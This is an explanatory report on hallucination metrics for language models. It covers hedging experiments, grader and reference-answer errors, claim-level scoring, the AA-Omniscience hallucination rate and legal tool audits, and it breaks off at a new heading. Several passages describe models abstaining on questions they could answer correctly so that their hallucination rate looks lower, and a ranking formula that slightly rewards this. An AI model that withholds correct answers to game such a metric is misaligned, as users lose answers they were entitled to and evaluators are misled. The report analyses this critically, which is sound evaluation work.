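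Hedges can help users. According to *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found that first-person hedges made people's own answers more accurate and lowered their confidence in the model's answer and their willingness to act on it. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes the same experiment as showing less reliance on wrong suggestions. However, *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites it as showing no gain in accuracy.

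An experiment by Poelitz and colleagues shows how much the placement of hedges matters. An AI had tried to pick puzzle pieces from a person's descriptions, and 210 participants judged from its messages whether it had picked the right ones. With the original messages, participants accepted 78% of the wrong picks and couldn't tell them from the correct ones. The researchers then added a precise description of each chosen piece, and a hedge on the picks they knew were wrong. With these changes, participants accepted only 36% of the wrong picks and still accepted 74% of the correct ones.

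If only accepted errors do harm, this removed slightly more than half of the harm. In the 100-answer example, that reduction would be enough if the penalty for an error is 3, but not if it is 9. This is a best case, because no real system can identify which of its answers are wrong, and some of the improvement may have come from the descriptions.

When Poelitz and colleagues instead placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, participants deferred to the hedges but didn't make better decisions. That uncertainty had an AUROC of only about 0.55 for detecting errors. Wording can faithfully reflect a model's confidence even if that confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, but hedges can only guide users well if it does so to some extent.

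Showing doubt with numbers or highlights may not work any better than expressing it in words. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. Participants saw either no uncertainty information or one of three kinds: a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or highlights on doubtful words. They got 66% of the questions right without the information and 62% to 65% with it, differences that were not statistically significant.

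The displays still changed what people did. Highlighting doubtful words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Showing a score for each step reduced web searches from 34% of questions to 25%. Some participants may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. The scores were probably poor, since models like this one often assign high confidence to wrong answers. Better scores might have helped more.

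The effect of confident wording also varies by language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) estimated the risk of overreliance by combining how often models sounded too sure with how often people relied on such wording. The risk was nearly 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English. A developer who has matched hedges to confidence levels in English should therefore retest them in each new language.

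## Measuring the gain when the reference answers are incomplete

A claim that a method halves hallucinations compares two error rates, and both depend on how the answers were graded. If the same grading errors occur with and without the method, a real gain usually looks smaller than it is. If the method changes the form of the answers, for example by making them shorter, the grading can show a gain when there was none.

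### Three ways to grade an answer

Most tests of short answers compare each reply with a reference answer that the test's makers wrote in advance and treat as true. In SimpleQA, for example, a second language model, the grader, reads the question, the reference answer and the reply, and marks the reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, kept the answers short because long replies can contain dozens of claims. It leaves open whether models that improve on short questions also improve in long answers.

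In other tests, the grader checks whether a source text supports the reply. This method suits summaries and answers based on retrieved documents, but it measures faithfulness to the source rather than truth.

A grader can also search the web. SAFE, the best-known system of this kind, splits a long answer into single claims, runs about five searches for each and judges the claim from the results. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HalluHard* that the search service returns only snippets of each page. SAFE can therefore reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table further down the page, or accept a false one because a vague snippet seems to confirm it.

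### When the reference answer is wrong

Suppose 3% of a test's reference answers are wrong, which is the estimate for SimpleQA that Fan and colleagues cite. A model answers every question and gets a share e of them wrong. On the 97% of questions with a sound reference answer, the grader finds the true error rate. On the other 3%, a correct reply conflicts with the reference answer, so the grader marks it wrong. Assume also that a wrong reply never happens to match a wrong reference answer. Then the whole 3% counts as errors:

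measured error rate = 0.97 × e + 3%.

If the true error rate falls from 5% to 2%, the measured rate falls from about 7.9% to 4.9%, which makes a 60% relative reduction look like 37%. The difference in percentage points hardly changes (2.9 instead of 3), so it is the safer figure to quote.

The problem is minor for a weak model. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a fall in the true error rate from 50% to 25% would still be measured as a 47% reduction. But some systems are now close to the highest score the reference answers allow. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking with web search gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right. With the same 3% of reference answers wrong, about three-fifths of its apparent failures would be mistakes in the test.

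If the model's errors are spread evenly, only 5% of its replies to the faulty questions are wrong, so the assumption about matching matters little. But it matters a lot if the model and the test's makers took the same falsehood from the same web page. In the extreme case, the model gets every faulty question wrong and its replies match the wrong reference answers, so its true error rate is 5% but its measured rate is 2%. Correcting only those matching errors lowers the true rate to 2% and raises the measured rate to 5%, so the improved model looks worse.

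Outdated reference answers cause a similar problem. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) compared models' replies with both the stored answers and current facts, and in 70% of its comparisons the models agreed more with the current facts. Scoring against the stored answers penalized newer models more, because they gave up-to-date answers more often. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) avoids the problem by asking only about facts that don't change or that the question ties to a date, such as who was US president in 1995.

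### Cleaning SimpleQA

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000 in steps and measured Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score after each one. F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted questions.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
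| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI developers' use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove or correct questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that leading models all got right | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Most of the removed questions had no problem with their answers. SimpleQA had many similar questions, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and nearly a third of all its questions asked for a date. Only 145 questions were removed because their sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous.

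Those 145 were 12% of the questions left at that stage, four times the 3% estimate. But the two figures aren't comparable, because when choosing among similar questions, Haas and colleagues preferred the ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all failed. Every good model fails a question whose reference answer is wrong, so this preference would have raised the share of faulty questions. Any hard test built by keeping the questions that current models get wrong will probably have the same problem.

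Fixing the conflicts and the numerical answers raised Gemini's score by 4.4 points, but removing easy questions then reversed most of that gain, leaving the final score nearly identical to the original. Some other models had larger overall changes. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4 lost 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.4, while o4-mini gained 2.9. Removing the easy questions may explain part of this, since the selection directly disadvantaged GPT-4o and an older Claude model.

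The numerical ranges show how hard it is to decide what counts as correct. For a question about how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, the reference answer is 8,282. The old grader rejected the reply "8,333", but the new one accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. For large quantities the margin is about 5%, so a model asked for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 can be off by 100,000 and still be marked correct.

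Haas and colleagues also changed how hedged replies are graded. A reply that lists several guesses without choosing one now counts as not attempted, but one that hedges and then settles on a wrong answer still counts as incorrect, so the test can't measure the benefit of expressing doubt.

Tests also differ in how they grade abstentions. The new rules treat "I cannot find any information" as not attempted. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean test modelled on SimpleQA, found that graders were too generous with this label. The Korean test marks a reply as incorrect if the model invents an excuse, such as a claim that no clear records exist. The same sentence could therefore lower a model's wrong-answer share on one test and raise it on the other.

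### True statements that the reference answer lacks

One SimpleQA question asks who governed Assam from February to May 1949, and the reference answer is Sri Prakasa. A model names him and adds the dates he took and left office, which aren't in the reference answer. SimpleQA Verified's grader ignores the added dates. Under a grader that requires the reference answer to support every claim, the reply counts as a hallucination. A grader that checks whether every claim is true has to look up the dates.

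In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of rule matters. Three small models each answered 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. A person labelled all 900 answers as hallucinated or not, checking outside sources where the reference answer wasn't enough. Seven language models then graded the same answers under different instructions. The "support" instruction counts an answer as hallucinated if it contains anything the reference answer doesn't back up, while the "truth" instruction requires a contradiction or a false claim.

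The table adds up the results for the three answering models. By the human labels, 45% of the answers were hallucinated.

| Grader and instruction | Answers marked as hallucinated | Correct answers marked as hallucinated | Hallucinated answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, support | 86% | 76% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4, truth | 48% | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini, support | 71% | 51% | 4% |
| GPT-5-mini, truth | 44% | 12% | 16% |
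| Claude Opus 4.7, support | 49% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, truth | 44% | 11% | 14% |

Changing the instruction lowered the share of the same answers that GPT-5.4 labelled hallucinated from 86% to 48%. Claude seems to have applied the first instruction less literally, so a stronger grader isn't automatically more suitable. The last row also shows that an accurate total can hide errors on individual answers. Claude's 44% is almost exactly the human figure, but it disagreed with the human labels on 112 of the 900 answers, and the two kinds of mistake cancelled out.

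One person produced most of the human labels. A second person labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed strongly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The answering models were small and old, and better models might add fewer false details.

Incomplete reference lists cause the same problem when a model extracts facts from a document. In *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (2026), graders found that the document supported 16% to 21% of the facts the benchmark had marked wrong. Counting those facts as correct would raise one model's precision from 0.42 to 0.54 and another's from 0.31 to 0.42.

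### Do automatic graders agree with people?

*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a grader, which agreed almost perfectly with two people on 400 short answers (kappas of 0.93 and 0.97). The people, like the grader, compared each answer with the reference answer. Their agreement shows that a model can do this comparison as well as a person, but it can't reveal that a reference answer is wrong or incomplete. The result therefore seems compatible with that of Valjakka and colleagues, despite the apparent contradiction.

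Model graders agree less with people on harder material, and they can be either too strict or too lenient. On questions about statutes, *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found that the grader rejected 10.8% of all answers even though people accepted them, and accepted 0.9% that people rejected. The grader was often stricter than people about answers that were correct but vague. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a small test of a chatbot that explains university policies, GPT-5.4 was more lenient than people, giving an average correctness score of 1.44 out of 2 compared with their 1.24. Agreement between them was low, with a kappa of 0.14.

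How closely a grader matches human labels can also depend on who did the labelling. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three graders with two annotators who had labelled different sets of claims. The graders agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and with the other on 80% to 90%.

The effect on a claimed gain is easy to calculate. Let a be the share of correct answers that the grader marks wrong, and b the share of wrong answers that it marks correct. Then

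measured error rate = e × (1 − b) + (1 − e) × a.

In the legal test, a is 15% and b is 3%. With that grader, a true fall from 5% to 2% would look like a fall from 19.1% to 16.6%, so a 60% reduction would look like 13%. This distortion is much larger than it would be if 3% of the reference answers were wrong.

This assumes that the grader treats both versions of the system alike, which may not be true. Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra material from a set of answers and graded them again under the "support" instruction. The share of correct answers marked as hallucinated fell from 53% to 23%. If the true error rate stayed at 5% and the grader missed no errors, a method that shortened answers in this way without correcting any errors would lower the measured rate from 55% to 27%.

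### Audits of detectors and fact-checkers

Faulty grading also distorts research on hallucination detectors such as semantic entropy. Many of these studies graded answers with ROUGE, a measure of how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) graded the answers again with GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with people far more often, and recalculated each detector's AUROC. These are the results for Mistral 7B on Natural Questions:

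| Detector | AUROC, graded by ROUGE | AUROC, graded by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Eigenscore | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Semantic entropy moves from last to first among these four methods. (*The Illusion of Progress* reports a 45.9% drop for perplexity, but it divides the drop by the new value. Relative to the old value, the drop is 31%.) This case was one of the worst, but for Llama 3.1 8B the average AUROC of semantic entropy and perplexity barely changed.

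Answer length probably explains much of the inflation in detectors' measured performance. A long answer shares a smaller proportion of its words with a short reference answer, so it tends to get a low ROUGE score and be counted as a hallucination. This makes a detector that responds to length appear to work. Simple measures of length performed at least as well as semantic entropy, so developers should compare any new detector with a word count.

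Fact-checking models, which decide whether a text supports a statement, have their own benchmarks, and these contain errors too. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) took 1,749 examples from 14 such benchmarks. They picked out 344 on which at least one of four leading models disagreed with the label and gave reasons that three further checks accepted. Two people then examined each example and concluded that the label was wrong in 117 cases, the example was ambiguous in 159 and the model was wrong in 68. One ambiguous case depends on whether the reader knows that "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club.

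At least 6.7% of the labels were wrong and 9.1% of the examples were ambiguous. Correcting the labels and dropping the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the models. MiniCheck, a small specialised fact-checker, went from slightly above OpenAI's o1 (73.4 to 72.7) to below it (81.2 to 85.4).

Re-examining only the cases where models and labels disagree saves work, but it favours the models, because nobody checks the cases where a model agrees with a wrong label. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) re-examined only these disagreements in two sets of summaries, and the models' accuracy rose. Their accuracy was likely to rise whatever the quality of the other labels. Seo and colleagues partly avoided this bias by excluding from their ranking the four models that had found the errors.

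### Scoring long answers claim by claim

*FActScore* (2023) introduced the usual way to grade long answers. A program splits the answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks them against a source such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts the source supports, averaged over the questions the model answers.

According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), checking facts against a source assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts are equally important and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Even when these assumptions hold, a true detail about someone's childhood counts as unsupported if their Wikipedia article leaves it out. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) rechecked the same biographies using only the subject's Wikipedia article. Precision, the share of claims supported,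 fell by about 20 points for the methods that write long answers, and the methods' ranking changed.

*FActScore* itself warns that a model can raise its score by abstaining more often or stating fewer facts. Researchers therefore add a measure of completeness. If an answer has S supported claims and N unsupported ones, the usual formulas, which *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses, are:

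- precision = S / (S + N)
- recall at K = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K
- F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

K is the number of supported claims a complete answer should contain, and someone has to choose it. In the earlier example, a model cuts its answer from 20 claims, 16 of them supported, to its five safest.

| Answer | Precision | F1 if K is 20 | F1 if K is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
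| 20 claims, 16 supported | 80% | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 5 claims, 5 supported | 100% | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The longer answer scores higher if K is 20, and the shorter one scores higher if K is 5. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* set K from the typical number of claims in a pool of models' answers, and changing the pool changed the scores of identical answers by more than 0.1.

The same study found other ways the score depends on conventions. Two scoring runs produced the same list of claims for fewer than half of the answers. Long answers also contained true but irrelevant claims, and removing them lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on a broader set of questions. One method, FAITH, scored 0.10 on that broader set when answers without claims counted as zero and 0.78 when they were left out, which implies that about 87% of its answers contained no claims.

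A count of supported claims can still reward trivia. *Beyond Precision* (2026) therefore uses source documents to identify the facts an answer should contain and weights them by relevance and importance. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues that a flat list of facts cannot capture whether an answer puts events in the right order or groups things correctly.

Scoring strictly for completeness can also conflate omissions with false statements. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) ask models for a 200-word overview of a person or thing that includes three particular facts. Their checker marks a fact as incorrect if the model states it wrongly or leaves it out. A developer who wants to know how often a model invents things needs to count wrong statements and omissions separately.

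### Checking citations in full

Fan and colleagues tried to get better evidence by making models cite their sources. HalluHard has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. For every topic except programming, the grading works as follows:

1. A program extracts claims that come with a citation, and the test samples five from each reply.
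2. The grader searches for the cited source, up to five times, and downloads whole pages and PDF files.
3. It selects the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words in all.
4. It decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

Two people checked just over 120 claims from ten replies and agreed 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The HalluHard grader matched their joint verdict on 87.9% of claims, compared with 84.9% for an OpenAI model with web search and 81.8% for SAFE. The difference between the HalluHard grader and the OpenAI model amounts to about four claims, so reading full sources may be better, but this sample is too small to establish it.

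Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate fell from 60% to 30% with web search, a difference far too large for grading mistakes of this size to explain. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the rate fell from 54% to 38%. On research questions, search reduced the share of GPT-5.2's claims that cited a wrong or nonexistent source from 28% to 6%, but the cited source still failed to support 52% of the claims, down from 74%.

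Testing models over several turns exposed errors that a single question would miss. On research questions, between 4% and 20% of the false references in a model's first reply reappeared in later replies.

HalluHard's hallucination rates differ from rates of false statements. Under its instructions for legal claims, a citation fails if any detail is wrong, such as the year, and a claim fails if the source supports only part of it. The benchmark therefore counts a true statement with a faulty citation as a hallucination, but doesn't check false statements that have no citation. Fan and colleagues argue that sampling a fixed number of claims keeps models comparable. This limits the influence of very long replies, but a model that makes only safe claims will still score better than one that also attempts difficult ones.

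### A biography checked by its subject

In *MonperrusBench* (2026), the software researcher Martin Monperrus asked roughly 30 models for a biography of himself and checked every reply from personal knowledge, so he needed no reference answers. Thirteen models made no errors. Others invented awards, universities and a birth date, and Grok 4 made nine errors.

Such a check can settle claims that no public source covers. But the test has only one question about one subject, and it counts errors but not correct facts. GPT-5 nano, one of the thirteen, also wrote the shortest reply, about an eighth as long as the longest. Qwen3-235B avoided errors by saying that no widely known person had that name.

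Monperrus then tested whether models could do the checking. Each model received a biography and a list of all the false statements found by hand, and had to identify which ones the biography contained. GPT-4o mini reached an F1 of 0.29 (a score combining the share of its reports that were right with the share of errors it found), and Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.93. Gemini 3 Pro had made four errors in the biography it wrote, so it was much better at recognising listed falsehoods than at avoiding them. Such a checker can't find falsehoods that aren't on the list, and a changed model may well produce some.

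### How to judge a claimed gain

A developer who wants to know whether a method really reduces hallucination can check five things.

1. Equal coverage. If the new version abstains more often, compare the two at matched coverage, as described in the first section. For long answers, compare the number of supported claims as well as the share.

2. The whole curve. One pair of figures may only show the old system with a stricter threshold. Yona and colleagues ask researchers to fix an error rate and show that the new method gives more correct answers at that rate, and to repeat this at several rates.

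3. A sample checked by people. They should not know which version wrote an answer, and they should be free to look beyond the reference answer. If the answers are short, the cheapest approach is to check every question on which the two versions disagree. Where both give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so those questions can't contribute to the gain. To estimate the error rates themselves, people also need to check a random sample that includes answers the grader accepted.

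4. An uncertainty interval. On 100 questions, a fall from five errors to two gives a 95% interval for the gain of roughly −2 to +8 percentage points, which includes no gain at all. On 1,000 questions with the same error rates, the interval is about 1.4 to 4.6 points. (Both figures treat the two sets of answers as independent.) The interval covers only the luck of which questions were in the test. Wrong reference answers and a biased grader can shift the result by more, and adding questions of the same kind doesn't help.

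5. Unrelated abilities. Yona and colleagues recommend testing reasoning, programming and creative writing, because a model that has learned to decline obscure questions may also become evasive about well-known facts. The tests should include safety refusals, which some truthfulness methods weaken, and ordinary questions that the old version answered correctly.

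## Reading the published figures for models and products

Someone choosing a model usually has only published scores to go on. Coverage of new models often includes the "hallucination rate" from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis. This rate is easy to misread because a model with a lower rate can make as many errors as one with a higher rate, or more.

### How AA-Omniscience works

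*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were too easy or ambiguous. Models answer from memory, without documents or web search. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than a wrong answer.

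A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts the replies into four classes. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the tested model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

If a model gives c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers and abstains a times, the three measures are:

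- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- AA hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100 and sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1. In the first results, from November 2025, a program that always abstained would have scored 0 and come fourth among 36 models. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a score of 4.8.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of AA-Omniscience, which it says has 3,000 questions. The results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, explains that the new version drops "saturated" questions, so most models score lower on it even though the models haven't changed.

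### What the denominator does

The AA hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator. It therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a correct one. In this example, two models each face 100 questions, and the last column shows the second model after it becomes more cautious:

| | Model A | Model B | Model B, more cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 70 | 50 |
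| Wrong | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Abstained | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| AA hallucination rate | 50% | 67% | 40% |
| Risk | 43% | 22% | 29% |
| Omniscience Index | 10 | 50 | 30 |

Model B gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than Model A, but its rate is higher because its denominator has only 30 questions. The cautious version withholds 20 answers that would have been right and prevents no errors, yet its rate falls from 67% to 40%. Abstaining too often can by itself make a model look more honest.

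The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is the rate multiplied by the share it didn't get right. In September 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported an accuracy of 63% and a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the older version of the test. The model therefore answered about 19% of all questions wrongly (0.51 × 37%). The two percentages add up to more than 100%, which is a sign that they have different denominators.

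The blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) says that GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, hallucinates three times as much as GLM-5.2, an open model. Their rates were 86% and 28%, but the number of wrong answers also depends on each model's accuracy. For example, if GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right and GLM-5.2 got 30%, they would have given wrong answers to about 37% and 20% of the questions. GPT-5.5 would then have given less than twice as many wrong answers as GLM-5.2 and nearly twice as many right ones.

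The misreading can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) writes that Google's model hallucinated 4.2% of the time on factual questions. But the article also indicates that the model got at least 45% of the questions right, so it got at most 2.3% wrong.

A model with little knowledge can also have a low hallucination rate. On the older version of the test, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Kalai and colleagues explain why a small model may recognize its limits more easily. A model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in that language, while a model with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

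### The latest figures

The table shows results on version 1.1, from October and November 2026. They come from Artificial Analysis' results page and two of its articles, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The last two columns and the figures marked "about" are calculated from the published figures. Risk here leaves out partially correct answers.

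| Model and effort setting | Correct | AA hallucination rate | Wrong, share of all questions | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 13% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | 65% to 79% | 59% | 12% to 21% | 14% to 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | 4.5% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |

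The range for GPT-6.2 Astra is wide because the article gives its accuracy only as a rank, second to Fable 5.2. Its accuracy must therefore lie between the figures for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

Opus 5.5 has a lower hallucination rate than Fable 5.2, but Fable 5.2 gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, so it's better on these questions whatever the penalty for an error.

The choice between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon depends on the penalty for each wrong answer. If that penalty is L, Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 12L and Carbon scores 58 − 4.5L. They tie when L is 2.8, so Carbon is better for someone who would give up three correct answers to avoid one wrong one. Argon overtakes Carbon when L is roughly 4.

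A newer model can also have a higher rate without making more errors. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50%, and that of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is 59%. If GPT-6 Astra got 60% of this version's questions right, GPT-6.2 Astra gives fewer wrong answers overall if it gets more than 66% right.

Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, came out on 18 November. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports small gains over Carbon in knowledge work, visual reasoning and coding, but doesn't mention hallucination, so Carbon's hallucination figures may not apply to Neon.

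### Effort settings and test versions

Many models let the user choose how long they reason before answering, and this setting can change the rate of wrong answers a lot. Carbon's rate is 11% at high effort and 4% at medium. Voss's headline figure of 4.2% is probably for medium effort, so a user who runs the model at high effort should expect a higher rate.

The version of the test matters too. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Argon an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15% on the old version. A month later, on version 1.1, Argon's accuracy was 48% and its hallucination rate was 4%. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate barely changed, from 51% to 50%.

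Dropping easy questions doesn't obviously explain Argon's improvement. Argon gave about 450 wrong answers on the old version. If the new version is a subset of the old one and Argon's replies stayed the same, nearly 400 of those errors must have been on the half of the questions that Artificial Analysis removed. Perhaps many of those questions had faulty reference answers, or the grading or the model changed. Whatever the cause, a rate from one version is a poor baseline for a rate from the other.

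Chance is a smaller problem. With 3,000 questions, the 95% interval for a model's accuracy is about 2 points either way, so a one-point lead could easily be chance, but the gap between Argon and Carbon is too large for that. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, which is some evidence that developers haven't trained their models on the questions Artificial Analysis has published.

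### Credit for abstaining in an overall ranking

Artificial Analysis also includes AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into one score. Accuracy contributes up to 10 points out of 100, and 1 minus the hallucination rate contributes up to 5. This addresses part of the complaint by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". A program that always abstained would earn 5 of these 15 points, as many as a model that answered every question and got half right.

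But the formula has the same problem with the denominator. Using the figures in the table, Fable 5.2 gets 10.0 points and Carbon gets 10.3, although Fable 5.2 scores 67 on the Omniscience Index and Carbon scores 54. If Fable 5.2 withheld one more correct answer in every 100 questions, it would lose 0.10 points for accuracy and gain 0.13 for its lower hallucination rate, so the ranking slightly rewards over-abstention at that point on the scale. The Omniscience Index avoids this by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones.

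### Do low rates now come with high accuracy?

In the first results, models with low hallucination rates tended to have lower accuracy. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% but an accuracy of 16%, and more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%.

That pattern is now much weaker. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 points. GPT-6 Astra got 63% right, so GPT-5.6 Sol must have got about 59% right, and wrong answers fell from about 38% of all questions to 19%.

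Gemini 4 Carbon answers about as many questions correctly as GPT-5.6 Sol did (58% and 59%), but it answers only about 4.5% wrongly, compared with 38% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results come from different versions of the test, so the ratio is uncertain, but the gap is very large. These results are evidence against a fixed trade-off, in which a model loses a set number of correct answers for every error it avoids.

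Published figures can hide the correct answers that a new model loses by abstaining, because the model may also have learned many more facts than the old one. Suppose a new model knows the answers to 10 more questions out of 100 but declines 6 questions that it would have got right. Its accuracy rises by 4 points, and the published figures would not show the 6 lost answers.

The results for Google's successive models look more like a trade-off. Argon scored 23 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the overall Intelligence Index, but its accuracy on AA-Omniscience was 5 points lower. Carbon's accuracy was then 10 points higher than Argon's, but wrong answers also rose, from about 2% of all questions to 4.5%. The model in the table with the fewest errors also has the lowest accuracy.

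I think the fairest reading is that developers have shifted the whole trade-off curve, but that avoiding more errors still means giving up some correct answers. The published figures don't show how many correct answers are lost for each error avoided. Models from different companies differ in size, training data and much else, so abstention alone doesn't explain a gap between them. The figures also give only one point for each effort setting, while a buyer would want to know how a model's risk changes as it answers fewer questions. If Fable 5.2 gave only its most confident 63% of answers, roughly Carbon's coverage, its risk might be higher or lower than Carbon's 7%, depending on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

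### Two older comparisons

The comparison of o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, described in the first section, shows how an uncontrolled comparison can mislead. The newer model gave 49 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and only 2 fewer correct ones, so abstaining seems to lose almost no correct answers. By Artificial Analysis' formula, the hallucination rates would be 99% for o4-mini and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

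But the comparison is between different models. The earlier test that changed only the prompt is a better guide. In that test, GPT-5-mini gained almost 6 points of accuracy when wrong answers carried no penalty. If gpt-5-thinking-mini was withholding as many correct answers, abstaining lost it about three times as many as the comparison suggests, though the tradeoff would still be worthwhile for most users.

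KGHaluBench, a benchmark by Robertson and colleagues, asks models for short overviews of people and things. Some models declined about half the questions. Two others had the same knowledge score, 38.8%, but one hallucinated on 30.0% of the questions and the other on 58.7%, so knowledge alone doesn't determine how often a model makes things up. However, the benchmark can count an omitted fact as an error, so some of the gap may come from what the models left out.

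### Legal research tools

Products add retrieval, prompts and filters to a model, so their error rates can differ greatly from the model's own. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put just over 200 legal questions to three research tools and GPT-4. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. "Incomplete" covers refusals and answers without proper support. The last column is calculated from the first two.

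| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, share of accurate and hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 17% | about 46% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 43% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 17% of the questions, but for different reasons, which the rate alone does not show. Lexis+ AI usually gave an accurate answer. Ask Practical Law AI gave an incomplete reply to more than 60% of the questions, and its complete answers were about as unreliable as those of GPT-4 without a legal database.

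Ask Practical Law AI may have given incomplete answers because it lacked the documents, since it searches a library of practical guides instead of the full body of case law. The study doesn't show that caution was the cause. All of these products have probably changed since 2024, so the figures are more useful for learning how to read such a study than for choosing a tool.

In Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a newer test that Artificial Analysis runs on 120 legal tasks, a document fails if it leaves out a required point. It also gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every requirement. This standard is sensible for work that a client will rely on, but a firm can't tell from the score which kind of failure to expect.

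### Chatbots and the news

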